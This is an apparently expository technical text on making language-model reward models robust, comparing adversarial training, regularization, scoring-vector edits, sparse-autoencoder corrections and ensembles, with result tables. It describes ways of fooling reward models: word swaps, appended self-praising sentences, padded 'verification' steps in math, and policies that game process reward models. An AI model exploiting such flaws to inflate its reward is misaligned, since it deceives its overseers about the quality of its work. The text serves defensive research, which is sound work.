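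The fourth method, projected gradient descent (PGD), shifts the numerical vectors that represent the tokens, not the text itself, by up to a distance ε in the direction that most increases the loss. It then trains on the shifted and unshifted versions together. The fifth paraphrases each response and penalizes any difference between the scores of the original and the paraphrase. A combined method uses all of these except paraphrasing, which improved robustness only slightly.

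The test used 100 prompts from RewardBench 2 on which every compared model ranked the responses correctly. Attacks edited each of the three rejected responses for up to 512 steps, trying 256 candidates per step, until a candidate outscored the chosen response. Swaps guided by a language model choose replacement words that fit the context, so the edited text reads more naturally. Mean accuracy is the average of RewardBench 2 and PPE, a benchmark of human preferences. Clean loss is the ordinary loss on unmodified development pairs.

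| Adversarial training | Random edits succeed | HotFlip swaps succeed | Language-model-guided swaps succeed | Clean loss | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 0.184 | 63.3% |
| Random edits, medium strength | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 0.174 | 63.0% |
| Random edits, high strength | 29.7% | 70.0% | 95.0% | 0.182 | 63.6% |
| HotFlip, medium | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 0.176 | 63.2% |
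| HotFlip, high | 30.3% | 42.0% | 89.7% | 0.179 | 62.8% |
| PGD, medium | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 0.174 | 63.3% |
| Sentence insertion, medium | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.173 | 63.4% |
| Paraphrasing, medium | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 0.171 | 62.7% |
| Combined, medium | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.177 | 62.9% |

Combined training reduced the success rate of random edits from 93.3% to 62.7%. Swaps guided by a language model still worked 97% of the time, but they took 83 steps on average instead of 49. Inserting a sentence almost never raised the combined model's score for a chosen response, while it raised the ordinary model's score 2.3% of the time.

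Some of the successful swaps may have improved the response. In one published example, the attack edits the last steps of a harmful step-by-step guide, adding a warning that such content is illegal. The edited guide is still bad, but a somewhat higher score for it is partly justified.

None of the accuracy changes at medium strength is larger than 0.6 points. Lin and colleagues found about the same spread between seeds of the same ordinary model, so these differences are too small to rank the methods. The averages also include RewardBench 2, which is mostly not based on human preferences, so PPE is more relevant to agreement with people. On PPE, accuracy fell from 61.3% to 60.7% with medium combined training but was 61.4% at high strength. With an 8-billion-parameter reward model, it rose from 63.4% to 64.2% at medium strength and 63.9% at high strength. These figures don't consistently show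 a loss of agreement with human preferences.

For each single method, Tamber and colleagues chose only hardening strengths with lower clean loss than the ordinary model, which made any drop in agreement with human preferences hard to find. They aimed for a medium strength that minimized clean loss, then chose a lower and a higher strength with more clean loss than the medium one.

With random edits, the high setting may be close to the point where clean loss becomes worse than with ordinary training. The loss was 0.176 at the lowest strength, 0.174 at 64 times that strength and 0.182 at the high setting, which was 64 times stronger again. The ordinary model's loss was 0.184, and one more increase of that size might well have taken the loss past it. The study therefore doesn't show where clean loss becomes worse, but it does show that a developer can make a model much more resistant to random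 edits before then, since the high setting cut their success rate to 30%.

Clean loss is also an imperfect guide to accuracy. Paraphrasing gave the lowest clean loss in the table but the lowest mean accuracy. A reward model can lower its loss by being less confident about pairs it ranks wrongly, without ranking any more pairs correctly.

### Policies trained with the combined method

High-strength combined training gave the 8-billion-parameter reward model a higher clean loss than ordinary training (0.158 compared with 0.157), while medium strength gave a lower one (0.154). Mean accuracy was 67.1% at high strength, 66.9% with ordinary training and 67.8% at medium strength.

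Tamber and colleagues then trained policies against all three reward models and had Gemini 3 Flash compare their outputs on 1,774 prompts, showing each pair in both orders. With a KL penalty of β = 0.01, the judge preferred the policy from the high-strength reward model in 46.5% of comparisons and the one from the ordinary reward model in 42.5%, with the rest tied. With β = 0.02, the figures were 45.8% and 38.9%. Both differences were significant. The policy from the medium-strength reward model did about as well as the high-strength one, with no significant difference between them. In this experiment, a slightly worse clean loss did not lead to a worse policy.

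All the reward models were put on the same scale before training, so the hardened ones could not look safer just because their scores were smaller. But the policies trained with hardened models still moved less from the starting policy, so the comparison was not at equal KL divergence. Doubling β, which holds a policy closer to its start, reduced the ordinary policy's average advantage over the initial model from 0.29 to 0.21 on the judge's scale of −2 to 2. If the ordinary policy had done worse than the others only because it moved too far, this change should have helped. The result suggests that it was not yet overoptimized, and that the hardened reward models led to better policies for some other reason. The differences are small, however, and all the judgments come from a single judge model.

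### Larger models and stronger searches

Using a larger reward model might be an alternative to adversarial training. Tamber and colleagues tested three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2, a family trained on 26 million preference pairs and, as far as they knew, without adversarial training.

| Model size | Random edits succeed | HotFlip swaps succeed | Language-model-guided swaps succeed | Inserted sentence raises score |
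|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 86.0% | 86.3% | 95.0% | 0.46% |
| 3 billion | 57.3% | 68.3% | 89.7% | 0.56% |
| 8 billion | 84.0% | 88.0% | 93.7% | 2.01% |

The middle-sized reward model was the most robust against all three kinds of edits, and the largest was the worst at ignoring inserted sentences. Gao and colleagues found that larger proxy reward models withstood optimization better, but they measured how much quality a policy lost. These attacks test whether an edited response can win a single comparison, and robustness to them need not improve with size.

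Random edits succeeded less often against the 3-billion-parameter Skywork model than against Tamber and colleagues' own model after combined training. Ordinary training can therefore sometimes make a model as robust to simple edits as adversarial training does, but these two models differ in so many ways that the reason for the gap is unclear.

These comparisons depend heavily on the size of the search. In a test on a retrieval model, which scores how well a passage answers a query, a small search with random edits succeeded 72% of the time against the ordinary model and 9% against one trained to resist such edits. A larger search narrowed the gap, succeeding almost 100% of the time against the ordinary model and 78% against the hardened one.

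### Adversarial training for step-by-step reasoning

Process reward models score each step of a solution instead of the complete response, and developers use them mostly for math. In one experiment in *Reward Under Attack* (Mahoney, Keutzer and Gholami, 2026), policies trained on competition problems exploited these models, scoring above 0.9 out of 1 while getting fewer than 4% of the answers right. Adversarial examples are easier to label in math because a program can check the final answer.

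*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains a generator to turn correct steps into errors that the reward model accepts. The generator gets +1 for a wrong step that the reward model accepts, 0 for a wrong step that it rejects and −1 for a step that is still correct. The reward model gets +1 for each correct verdict and −1 for each wrong one. Half of its training examples are correct steps from the original solutions. The other half come from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that the reward model can still catch old errors.

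They measured how many problems a language model solved when the reward model guided its choice of steps. The strongest baseline was ReST-MCTS, another way of training process reward models. Results differed between familiar and unfamiliar problems:

| Language model solving the problems | MATH500, ReST-MCTS | MATH500, adversarial | OlympiadBench, ReST-MCTS | OlympiadBench, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
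| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.6% | 91.4% | 84.3% | 89.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 91.0% | 91.0% | 84.7% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 93.2% | 91.4% | 84.3% | 90.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 81.4% | 80.0% | 40.3% | 44.0% |

On MATH500, which resembles the training data, the adversarial reward model matched the baseline or trailed it by up to 1.8 points. On the less familiar OlympiadBench, it led by 3.7 to 6.4 points. These results are consistent with adversarial training trading a little performance on familiar problems for better performance on new ones, but 1.8 points on MATH500 is only nine problems, and the baseline differs in more than the absence of an attacker. The scores also measure the solver's accuracy, which depends on more than how well the reward model ranks ordinary steps.

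A different weakness comes from averaging the scores of the steps. Suppose a solution has four steps with an average score of 0.70. Adding four steps that claim to verify the result, each scoring 0.95, raises the average to 0.825 even if the final answer is now wrong. In general, m extra steps with average score u change the average a of k existing steps by

m/(k + m) · (u − a).

In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) found 44 such exploits in a 7-billion-parameter model when they averaged the step scores, but only one when they used the lowest step score. This change requires no training and blocks attacks that add steps, because adding a step can never raise the lowest score. It leaves other attacks open, such as rewriting the weakest step.

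Adversarial training made the reward model harder to exploit. The loss combines the original training loss, which keeps the model from lowering every score, with a penalty whenever a wrong version of a solution outscores the correct one or scores too close to it. The share of successful exploits fell from 14.8% to between 3.7% and 7.4%. The model chose among four candidate solutions at least as accurately as before, and it got better at separating right from wrong solutions.

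This is encouraging but limited evidence that the repair doesn't reduce agreement with human preferences. The exploit rates match four, one and two cases out of 27, so the test may have included only 27 cases. In a separate replication, the repaired model ranked all 40 ordinary pairs correctly, but a model with a true accuracy of only 93% would do that about one time in twenty.

Shihab and Afrin also show why repairing many exploits doesn't guarantee safety against the worst one. They simulated 576 kinds of attack with known severity and repaired the ones a search found. When the search had covered 96% of them, the worst remaining attack was still 62% as severe as the worst one at the start. A policy needs to find only one exploit, so the share of known exploits that a developer has fixed can be a misleading measure of progress.

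### How faulty examples lower accuracy

Methods that generate adversarial pairs automatically will label some of them wrongly. When human raters checked Adv-RM's attacks on three public reward models, they confirmed the labels of 79% to 100% of the pairs. The rest were ties or had the better response labeled as worse. If 1,000 pairs were added to a dataset of 10,000 and 21% of them were wrong, about 2% of all the labels would be wrong because of the attack.

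Errors scattered at random would do little harm at that rate. In *Aligning to Illusions*, swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, and one of the reward models stayed above 61% accuracy with 30% swapped. But errors in adversarial pairs are not random, because Adv-RM selects responses that the target scores high and the second reward model scores low. Sometimes the target's score is right, and the new pair then trains the target to repeat the second model's mistake. If the second model scores very short answers too low, for example, many of the wrong pairs will have a good short answer as the rejected response. If 3% of ordinary test pairs depended on recognizing good short answers, and accuracy on those pairs fell from 80% to 40%, overall accuracy would fall by 1.2 points.

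The usual loss makes this worse, because its pull on a pair's scores is strongest where the model ranks the pair wrongly. For a score difference of m in favor of the labeled response, the strength of the pull is

1/(1 + eᵐ).

A preference pair's weight in the training gradient is 0.12 when the reward model agrees with the label by 2 points and 0.88 when it disagrees by 2 points. At these margins, an adversarial pair that the model still ranks against its label has about seven times the weight of an ordinary pair that it already ranks correctly. A few adversarial examples can therefore correct a serious flaw if their labels are right, but they can also do correspondingly more damage if their labels are wrong.

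Language-model judges don't reliably filter out the errors. Human raters confirmed 83% of the pairs from Adv-RM's attacks on one NVIDIA reward model, and DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 71%. Llama 405B confirmed only 24%, so filtering with it would have discarded most of the valid examples. Human raters could instead check a random sample. 200 pairs are enough to estimate an error rate near 20% to within about 5 or 6 points, which is precise enough to decide whether the whole set needs relabeling.

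Correctly labeled examples can still lower accuracy if they are too narrow. In REFORM's example of the misspelled refusal, the reward model should learn that refusing is better than helping with a crime, but it could also fit the new pair by learning that misspellings and stray capitals are good. Ordinary comparisons, in which careless writing more often loses, would correct this. The BeaverTails model trained only on adversarial pairs had no such comparisons, which may be why its accuracy was close to chance. The regression example from Raghunathan and colleagues works the same way.

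Training on narrow examples can also fail to improve robustness. In Adv-RM, every new rejected response comes from the attacker and every new chosen one from the initial policy. A reward model could fit these pairs by recognizing the attacker's style. It would then lose little accuracy on ordinary pairs but remain open to other attacks. Bukharin and colleagues partly check for this by training a new attacker in each round. Another check is to leave one kind of attack out of training and test the reward model on it. Tamber and colleagues' results suggest that this test will often reveal gaps. At medium strength, training on random edits reduced the success of random edits by 26 points but that of language-model-guided swaps by only 3.

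## Hardening by regularization, data augmentation and editing

Adversarial training corrects the mistakes that an attacker finds. A developer can also limit which features a reward model relies on by adding a term to the loss, adding training pairs in which a feature doesn't help predict the preferred response, or editing the trained model. This may block exploits that nobody has found yet, but it also affects how the model scores ordinary responses, where those features may indicate quality. Several of these methods have lowered accuracy more than adversarial training usually did, at least in some categories.

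### Giving paraphrases the same score

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered RewardBench pairs in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. The changes include paraphrasing the text, adding typos, and putting the comment "# bad" after every line of the correct code and "# good" after every line of the wrong code. Leading reward models often lost much of their accuracy on the altered pairs. Of the seven that output a score directly, the one with the highest accuracy on the original pairs lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes.

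In RewardBench's math pairs, the correct response always puts the final answer in a LaTeX box, and the wrong one always puts it under an "# Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats could lower a reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, so some of the accuracy on these pairs comes from recognizing the format.

To make a reward model more robust, Wu and colleagues train it to give a response y and its paraphrase ỹ similar scores. Their training data, HelpSteer2, contains ratings instead of choices, so the loss uses squared errors:

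(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²,

where s is the rating and α, the hardening strength, is 10. For comparison, they trained another model that treats each paraphrase as an extra example with the same rating.

| RewardBench category | Pairs | Ordinary training | Paraphrases as extra data | Paraphrase penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Original | 93.6% | 93.0% | 90.5% |
| Chat | Altered | 78.3% | 80.8% | 82.6% |
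| Chat Hard | Original | 70.6% | 67.5% | 66.4% |
| Chat Hard | Altered | 54.1% | 54.6% | 57.7% |
| Safety | Original | 84.6% | 79.8% | 78.9% |
| Safety | Altered | 75.3% | 72.6% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | Original | 86.6% | 85.2% | 84.9% |
| Reasoning | Altered | 65.9% | 67.0% | 69.1% |

The penalty lowered accuracy on the original pairs in every category, by 1.7 to 5.7 points. On the altered pairs, it raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points in three categories but lowered it by 2.2 points in Safety. Wu and colleagues suggest that Safety did worse because HelpSteer2 has no dedicated safety examples. But HelpSteer2 has no dedicated code or math examples either, and accuracy on the altered Reasoning pairs still rose.

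They measure robustness by how far accuracy drops from the original to the altered pairs. By that measure even Safety improved, with the drop shrinking from 9.2 points to 5.8, although accuracy fell on both sets of pairs. In Chat the drop shrank by 7.4 points, but 3.1 of those came from lower accuracy on the original pairs. Judging such a method therefore requires both accuracies, not just the difference.

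A simplified model suggests why the penalty lowers accuracy. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of independent features, and ordinary training would give one of them the weight w. Let v be the variance of that feature across responses and u the average squared change that paraphrasing makes to it. The loss above is then smallest when the weight is

w / (1 + αu/v).

With α = 10, a feature keeps 91% of its weight if u is 1% of v, 50% if u is 10% of v, and 9% if u equals v. The penalty shrinks every feature that paraphrasing changes, whether it is a stylistic habit or the exact wording that makes an answer correct. In the same model, using paraphrases as extra data is equivalent to setting α to 0.5, which is consistent with the milder effects in most of the table.

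Some of the lost accuracy may be harmless. If the penalized model relies less on the LaTeX box, it will rank fewer of the original math pairs correctly without being worse at math. The published figures don't separate this effect from a real loss.

Wu and colleagues also used both reward models for best-of-64 sampling and to choose responses for fine-tuning a policy. A judge model preferred the penalized model's outputs in every setting, in up to 59% of comparisons, and stricter control for length did not change the result. The penalized model was therefore the better one to optimize, even though it was less accurate in all four RewardBench categories. However, best-of-64 has a KL divergence of only about 3.2, so the experiment doesn't show how the model performs under heavy optimization.

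### Keeping the scores centered

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, blame overoptimization on the way the Bradley–Terry loss keeps favoring larger margins. A network can enlarge its margins by enlarging its hidden states, the internal vectors from which it computes scores, and the size of these vectors then varies unpredictably on unfamiliar text. Their remedy, batch sum-to-zero regularization, adds the term

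λ · (average score in the batch)²

to the usual loss. A batch is the set of pairs used in one training step, here 128.

Suppose a batch has two pairs with scores of 9 and 7, and −1 and −3. The average is 3, so the penalty is 9λ. Shifting the first pair to 6 and 4 and the second to −4 and −6 removes the penalty and leaves both margins at 2. The Bradley–Terry loss ignores such shifts, so the penalty can in principle be satisfied without changing any ranking. (The paper also describes the penalty as pulling on each score in proportion to its own size. That would fit a penalty on every squared score, which would shrink the margins too. A developer who copies the method should check which version the code uses.)

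In an experiment with a gold reward model, centering barely changed accuracy on responses like those in training (−0.02 to +0.45 points across four networks). On new prompts answered by new language models, agreement with the gold ranking rose for all four networks. The largest gain corresponds to ordering 80.5% of pairs correctly instead of 79.4%.

Hong and colleagues also tried a stricter constraint, dividing each margin by √(r(chosen)² + r(rejected)²), which lowered accuracy by 2.2 to 3.4 points on responses like those in training. The divided margin can never exceed √2, so the reward model can never assign a response more than about an 80% chance of being preferred, however obvious the choice. The division also makes the loss depend on the absolute level of the scores, which carries no information about preferences.

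The RM-Bench results show a tradeoff that is not visible in the overall score. The benchmark compares right and wrong answers written in plain, detailed and formatted styles. The right answer has the more elaborate style in easy comparisons, the styles match in normal ones, and the wrong answer has the more elaborate style in hard ones.

| λ | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
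| 0 (public Skywork model) | 88.4% | 74.0% | 47.8% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 87.4% | 74.3% | 47.9% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 85.0% | 73.5% | 52.1% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 81.9% | 72.5% | 55.7% | 70.0% |

The model in the first row comes from another team, so it may differ in more than λ. The other three rows are a fairer comparison. From the weakest to the strongest setting, accuracy rose by 7.8 points on hard comparisons and fell by 5.5 on easy ones, as we would expect from a model that relies less on style. ODIN's accuracy shifted similarly, toward pairs won by shorter responses and away from pairs won by longer ones. The 1.8-point fall on normal comparisons is more worrying, because style can't help or hurt there. It suggests that the strongest setting also removed some information about quality.

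Hong and colleagues used λ = 0.001 to train a policy. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares answers, was 9.02%, compared with 8.41% for the policy trained on the public Skywork model. The difference of 0.6 percentage points, which the paper reports as a 7% gain, could easily be chance. The clearer result is that the answers were 39% shorter and did no worse. In the experiment with a gold reward, the policy trained on centered scores kept improving in the second half of training, while the one trained on ordinary scores stagnated.

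Two methods from 2024 restrict the hidden states more directly. GRM trains the network to keep generating text while it learns to score, and its developers reported higher accuracy on tasks unlike the training data. InfoRM limits how much information about a response the network's internal representation can retain beyond what helps predict which response was chosen. In a later test on RewardHackBench, a 3-billion-parameter GRM model ranked 74.2% of pairs correctly, compared with 82.8% for a Skywork model of the same size. The two models were trained on different data, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of the regularization.

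### Pairing responses with unrelated prompts

*RRM* (2024) hardens a reward model by adding pairs in which one or both responses were written for a different prompt. If only one was written for the prompt, it wins, and if neither was, the label is a tie. Length and formatting can be seen without reading the prompt, so they don't help predict these labels. A reward model that scores the longer of two irrelevant answers 2 points higher has a loss of 1.13 on a tie, which is the average of its loss if the longer answer won (0.13) and if the shorter one won (2.13). Scoring them equally would lower the loss to 0.69.

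This method raised accuracy on RewardBench from 80.61% to 84.15%, but not in every category:

| Reward model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.77% | 51.54% | 78.54% | 94.58% | 80.61% |
| RRM | 96.51% | 65.57% | 83.90% | 90.62% | 84.15% |
| Change (points) | −1.26 | +14.03 | +5.36 | −3.96 | +3.54 |

Removing cues helped partly because of the choice of test set. Many Chat Hard pairs contain a polished but wrong response and a plainer correct one, so a model that rewards polish does badly on them. The same change could have lowered accuracy on held-out pairs from annotators who like polish.

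The added pairs also train the model in a new skill, judging whether a response answers its prompt. In 226 of the 456 Chat Hard pairs, the worse response is a fluent answer to a different or altered prompt, and RRM trains on almost exactly that distinction. It got 64 more Chat Hard pairs right. If all 64 were among the 226 off-topic pairs, accuracy on those pairs would have risen by 28 points, which is plausible for a model that started near chance. A developer could train one model with the ties and one without to find out how much of the gain came from ignoring cues.

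Part of the 4-point drop in Reasoning may be an artifact of the test. A reward model can recognize the LaTeX box in the math pairs without reading the prompt, so RRM discourages the model from relying on it. Retesting both models with the formats swapped would show how much of the drop comes from losing this shortcut.

The policy trained on pairs labeled by RRM also had a higher length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 (52.5%) than the policy trained on pairs labeled by the ordinary reward model (33.5%).

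RRM's added pairs don't show the reward model which differences matter between two relevant answers. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) adds pairs that differ in a real aspect of quality, with the better response labeled as preferred, and pairs that differ mainly in superficial features, labeled as ties. This raised average RewardBench accuracy by up to 5.4%. Training a model on which features to use as well as which to ignore should make it less likely to discard useful information, provided that whoever writes the pairs sorts the features correctly.

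### Removing directions from the scoring vector

HARVE, Liu and colleagues' method, hardens a finished reward model without retraining it. They tested it on RewardHackBench, their set of 1,203 pairs, each with a good response and one that exploits a known weakness. Of these pairs, 419 come from Chat Hard and 784 concern law, policy and compliance. For the 784, two New York attorneys drafted or revised the questions and good answers, and GPT-5-mini rewrote each answer with one flaw, such as an invented court case, a missing part of a legal test, or the removal of words like "likely". Three law students then reviewed the pairs. The flawed answers average 1.01 times the length of the good ones, so length barely helps to tell them apart.

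The eight reward models ranked 68% to 84% of the test pairs correctly, but each had at least one weak category. The GRM model preferred the good answer in only 21% of the pairs where the flawed answer had its appropriate caveats removed.

The last step in these reward models is a weighted sum, r = w · h, where h is the final hidden state and w is the scoring vector. For each model, Liu and colleagues target the three or four legal subcategories where it does worst on the training pairs. In each subcategory they take the pairs that fooled the model, subtract the good response's h from the flawed one's, and average the differences. The result is a direction along which the model wrongly raises its score. The edit is

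w_new = w − αPw,

where Pw is the part of w that lies along these directions and α is the hardening strength.

Suppose w = (3, 4) and the direction to remove is (1, 0). With α = 1, the new vector is (0, 4), and the first coordinate no longer affects the score. With α = 1.25, it is (−0.75, 4), so the model penalizes what it previously rewarded. Liu and colleagues chose α values from 1.10 to 2.50, so all eight edited models penalize the targeted directions. This penalty works well on pairs where the worse response always has the flaw, but a policy might raise its score by overcorrecting, for instance by hedging every statement.

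| Reward model | α | Targeted, before and after | Untargeted, before and after | RM-Bench hard, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 0.6B | 1.25 | 53.2% → 85.5% | 73.1% → 77.5% | 56.9% → 62.0% |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 1.10 | 58.9% → 78.9% | 74.2% → 75.4% | 59.6% → 59.5% |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 3B | 1.25 | 46.5% → 82.9% | 84.8% → 84.4% | 53.0% → 56.6% |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2 3B | 1.25 | 75.1% → 92.4% | 85.5% → 86.5% | 69.4% → 70.9% |
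| RM-Mistral 7B | 2.50 | 67.9% → 90.3% | 72.3% → 76.5% | 44.4% → 65.1% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 8B | 1.75 | 57.5% → 87.0% | 75.7% → 76.6% | 50.5% → 54.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 8B | 1.10 | 65.9% → 84.4% | 91.2% → 89.6% | 54.7% → 61.2% |
| InternLM2 20B | 1.60 | 73.2% → 88.4% | 82.8% → 80.9% | 62.7% → 63.8% |

The paper reports an average gain of 21.1 points on targeted subcategories, but the figures in its results table average 24.0. It also states that accuracy on untargeted subcategories rose for all eight models, but the table shows a drop for three. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 8B dropped from 91.17% to 89.58%, a net loss of 11 pairs out of 691. This drop would be statistically significant only if the edit changed the result on 31 pairs or fewer.

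The losses on RM-Bench are larger, but the averages hide them. The GRM model's average on the hard comparisons rose by 3.6 points, while its accuracy in math fell from 36.23% to 28.86%. It got 117 fewer of the 1,587 math comparisons right, but 126 more in chat and 143 more in code. InternLM2 1.8B's average barely changed. Its accuracy rose by 12 points in code, but fell by 4 in chat and by more than 5 on safety prompts that call for an answer instead of a refusal.

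Ordinary fine-tuning gave smaller gains with fewer losses. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each of the eight models on the 157 RewardHackBench training pairs mixed with five times as many general pairs. Targeted accuracy rose by only 7 points on average, but untargeted accuracy rose for every model. The fine-tuning was light, so a longer run might have produced larger gains and more losses.

### How the edit strength creates a tradeoff

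Liu and colleagues also varied α from 0 to 3 and plotted accuracy on both benchmarks. RewardHackBench accuracy generally rose at first, but too strong an edit lowered accuracy on one benchmark or the other. These curves are unusually clean evidence of a tradeoff, because α changes while the network, its training data and its random seed stay the same.

The shape follows from the formula. Let m be a pair's margin before the edit and c the part of that margin that comes from the targeted directions. The margin after the edit is

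m − αc.

A pair with m = −1 and c = −2 is ranked incorrectly at first, but becomes correct once α passes 0.5 and stays correct. A pair with m = 2 and c = 1.5 is ranked correctly at first and becomes incorrect once α passes 1.33. A weak edit mostly reverses pairs whose ranking the targeted directions dominated, while a stronger edit also reverses correctly ranked pairs where those directions were only part of the reason for the ranking. Since m and c don't depend on α, a developer who stores them for every test pair can calculate accuracy at any strength without running the reward model again.

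Liu and colleagues chose each α by weighing targeted accuracy against performance on RM-Bench, so the reported RM-Bench figures are probably somewhat inflated. They did not use the RewardHackBench test pairs in that choice. They did not train or select any policy with the edited models, so nobody knows whether a policy would find other weaknesses.

### Correcting scores with sparse features

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to look for fragile features inside the reward model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features, most of them zero, and reconstructs the hidden state from that list. Some features become much more active when somebody paraphrases a response to fool the reward model, or appends a sentence such as "This response is helpful and safe for general users."

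The study compares two ways of using these features. Feature steering switches off the 200 features whose activity rises most. Residual correction leaves the network unchanged and adds a weighted sum of all the features to its score. Training sets the weights so that this correction restores the right ranking on manipulated pairs and stays close to zero on ordinary ones.

The table shows RewardBench 2 accuracy for two Skywork reward models after each method was fitted to paraphrased HH-RLHF pairs.

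| Category | Llama 8B, original | Steering | Correction | Qwen 4B, original | Steering | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 80.8% | 74.3% | 80.8% | 76.6% | 53.3% | 75.6% |
| Focus | 98.0% | 92.9% | 98.4% | 96.4% | 59.4% | 96.6% |
| Math | 76.5% | 71.0% | 77.6% | 73.2% | 37.2% | 74.9% |
| Precise instructions | 61.2% | 40.0% | 58.8% | 45.0% | 29.4% | 43.1% |
| Safety | 95.1% | 95.8% | 95.3% | 92.0% | 93.1% | 92.9% |
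| Ties | 86.3% | 78.4% | 86.3% | 84.3% | 30.4% | 84.3% |

Steering lowered accuracy in every category except Safety, so a developer who tested only safety would have seen no loss. The autoencoder was trained only on HH-RLHF, and the fragile features came from that dataset's harmlessness pairs. For the Llama model, accuracy on precise instructions fell by 21 points, but that category has only 160 of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts and accounts for less than 2 points of the 5.6-point drop in the overall score.

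Much of this loss probably comes from the autoencoder's reconstruction rather than from the fragile features. Steering replaces the hidden state with this reconstruction, which omits whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. The choice of features made little difference. The Llama model's overall score stayed between 80.4% and 81.4% whichever dataset and manipulation the researchers used to choose them, and the Qwen model's stayed between 57.9% and 59.8%. On a third reward model, switching off 200 random features gave the same RewardBench 2 accuracy as switching off the chosen ones. A better autoencoder might therefore avoid much of the loss.

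Residual correction left the overall score almost unchanged for the Llama model (87.1%, against 87.0% originally) and unchanged at 83.0% for the Qwen model. But it restored the right ranking for only 20.5% of the paraphrased pairs with the Llama model, compared with 29.5% for steering. It did much better on appended sentences, restoring 81.3% of the rankings, and 68.7% when the sentences were of a kind it had not trained on.

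The study also reports accuracy on unmodified HH-RLHF pairs, but the researchers kept only pairs that the original model ranked correctly. Accuracy therefore starts at 100%, can only fall, and doesn't reflect any mistakes that a correction fixes. The RewardBench 2 results are more informative. As with HARVE, the researchers did not test with a policy.

### When a constraint removes information

Hardening can change how a reward model ranks some pairs. If the original model was right on most of those pairs, accuracy falls because the constraint removed something that helped predict the labels. If it was wrong on most of them, accuracy rises because the constraint removed something misleading.

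A feature that is informative in one reward model can be misleading in another. Liu and colleagues calculated a style direction for each model by comparing the hidden states of the longest and shortest good responses. Removing only this direction raised the GRM model's accuracy by 8.6 points on targeted subcategories and 4.0 points on untargeted ones, but lowered InternLM2 1.8B's accuracy by 15.4 and 11.2 points, respectively. The average effect across all eight models was close to zero, which hid these differences.

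A feature such as length may help predict the labels without indicating quality, and pairs of responses that match on that feature help distinguish its effect from that of quality. If hardening lowers accuracy only where the preferred response is longer or better formatted, the model has probably just stopped rewarding length or formatting. If accuracy also falls where both responses have the same length and format, as it did on the normal RM-Bench comparisons, the model has probably lost information about quality. A developer can run this check within each category, because the same constraint may remove a shortcut in chat but information needed to judge quality in math.

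### Scoring unfamiliar responses low

A pessimistic reward model lowers the score of a response when it is unsure about it. The usual way to do this is to train several reward models and use

μ − kσ,

where μ is the mean of their scores, σ is the standard deviation and k is the hardening strength. Suppose three models score an ordinary answer 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2, and an exploiting one 7, 1 and 1. The exploiting answer has the higher mean, 3 against 2. With k = 1, its score falls to 0.2, while the ordinary answer keeps 1.8. Taking the lowest of the three scores also puts the ordinary answer first.

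*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* found that conservative scoring of this kind practically eliminated overoptimization in best-of-n sampling. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023), however, found that ensembles reduce exploitation but don't eliminate it, because the models can share the same errors. For example, if all three models overrate long answers by the same amount, σ stays small and the penalty doesn't correct the error.

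How a penalty on disagreement between reward models affects accuracy depends on how that disagreement relates to quality in ordinary responses. If the two are almost unrelated, as Bukharin and colleagues found for their initial policy, the penalty adds mostly noise. Suppose the mean score ranks 75% of pairs correctly, the penalty is unrelated to quality, and both are normally distributed. Accuracy falls to 73.7% if the penalty varies 0.3 times as much between responses as the mean score does, and to 66.7% if it varies as much as the mean score. Averaging several models usually raises accuracy somewhat, which can offset the loss from a small penalty.

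The same penalty would have improved the ranking of responses from Adv-RM's attacker, where disagreement did signal low quality. A pessimistic reward model can therefore lose accuracy on held-out pairs but gain it on the outputs of a heavily optimized policy. It can also limit how much a policy improves, because the models may disagree as much about a good answer of a kind none of them has seen as they do about an exploit.

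## How much accuracy to give up: judging by the trained policy

Wu and colleagues' paraphrase penalty lowered accuracy in every RewardBench category, but the judge still preferred the responses selected by the reward model trained with the penalty. So a small loss of accuracy can be worth accepting. How much to accept depends on how the reward model will be used, because a loss that matters in best-of-4 sampling can be trivial in a long reinforcement learning run, and vice versa.

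### What one point of accuracy is worth

The simplest case is a reward model whose score equals true quality plus independent random noise, both normally distributed. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* uses this case as a baseline. The formula from the one-cue illustration, accuracy = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π, applies here with ρ as the correlation between the score and true quality. Optimization gives a fraction ρ of the gain from a perfect reward model at the same KL divergence.

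At 75% accuracy, ρ is 0.71, so the policy gets 71% of the possible gain. At 74%, it gets 68%. Losing that point of accuracy reduces the gain by about 3%, whether n is 4 or 1,000. True quality never falls as n grows, because a higher score means higher quality on average. These figures roughly estimate the effect of hardening that lowers accuracy by adding noise and changes nothing else.

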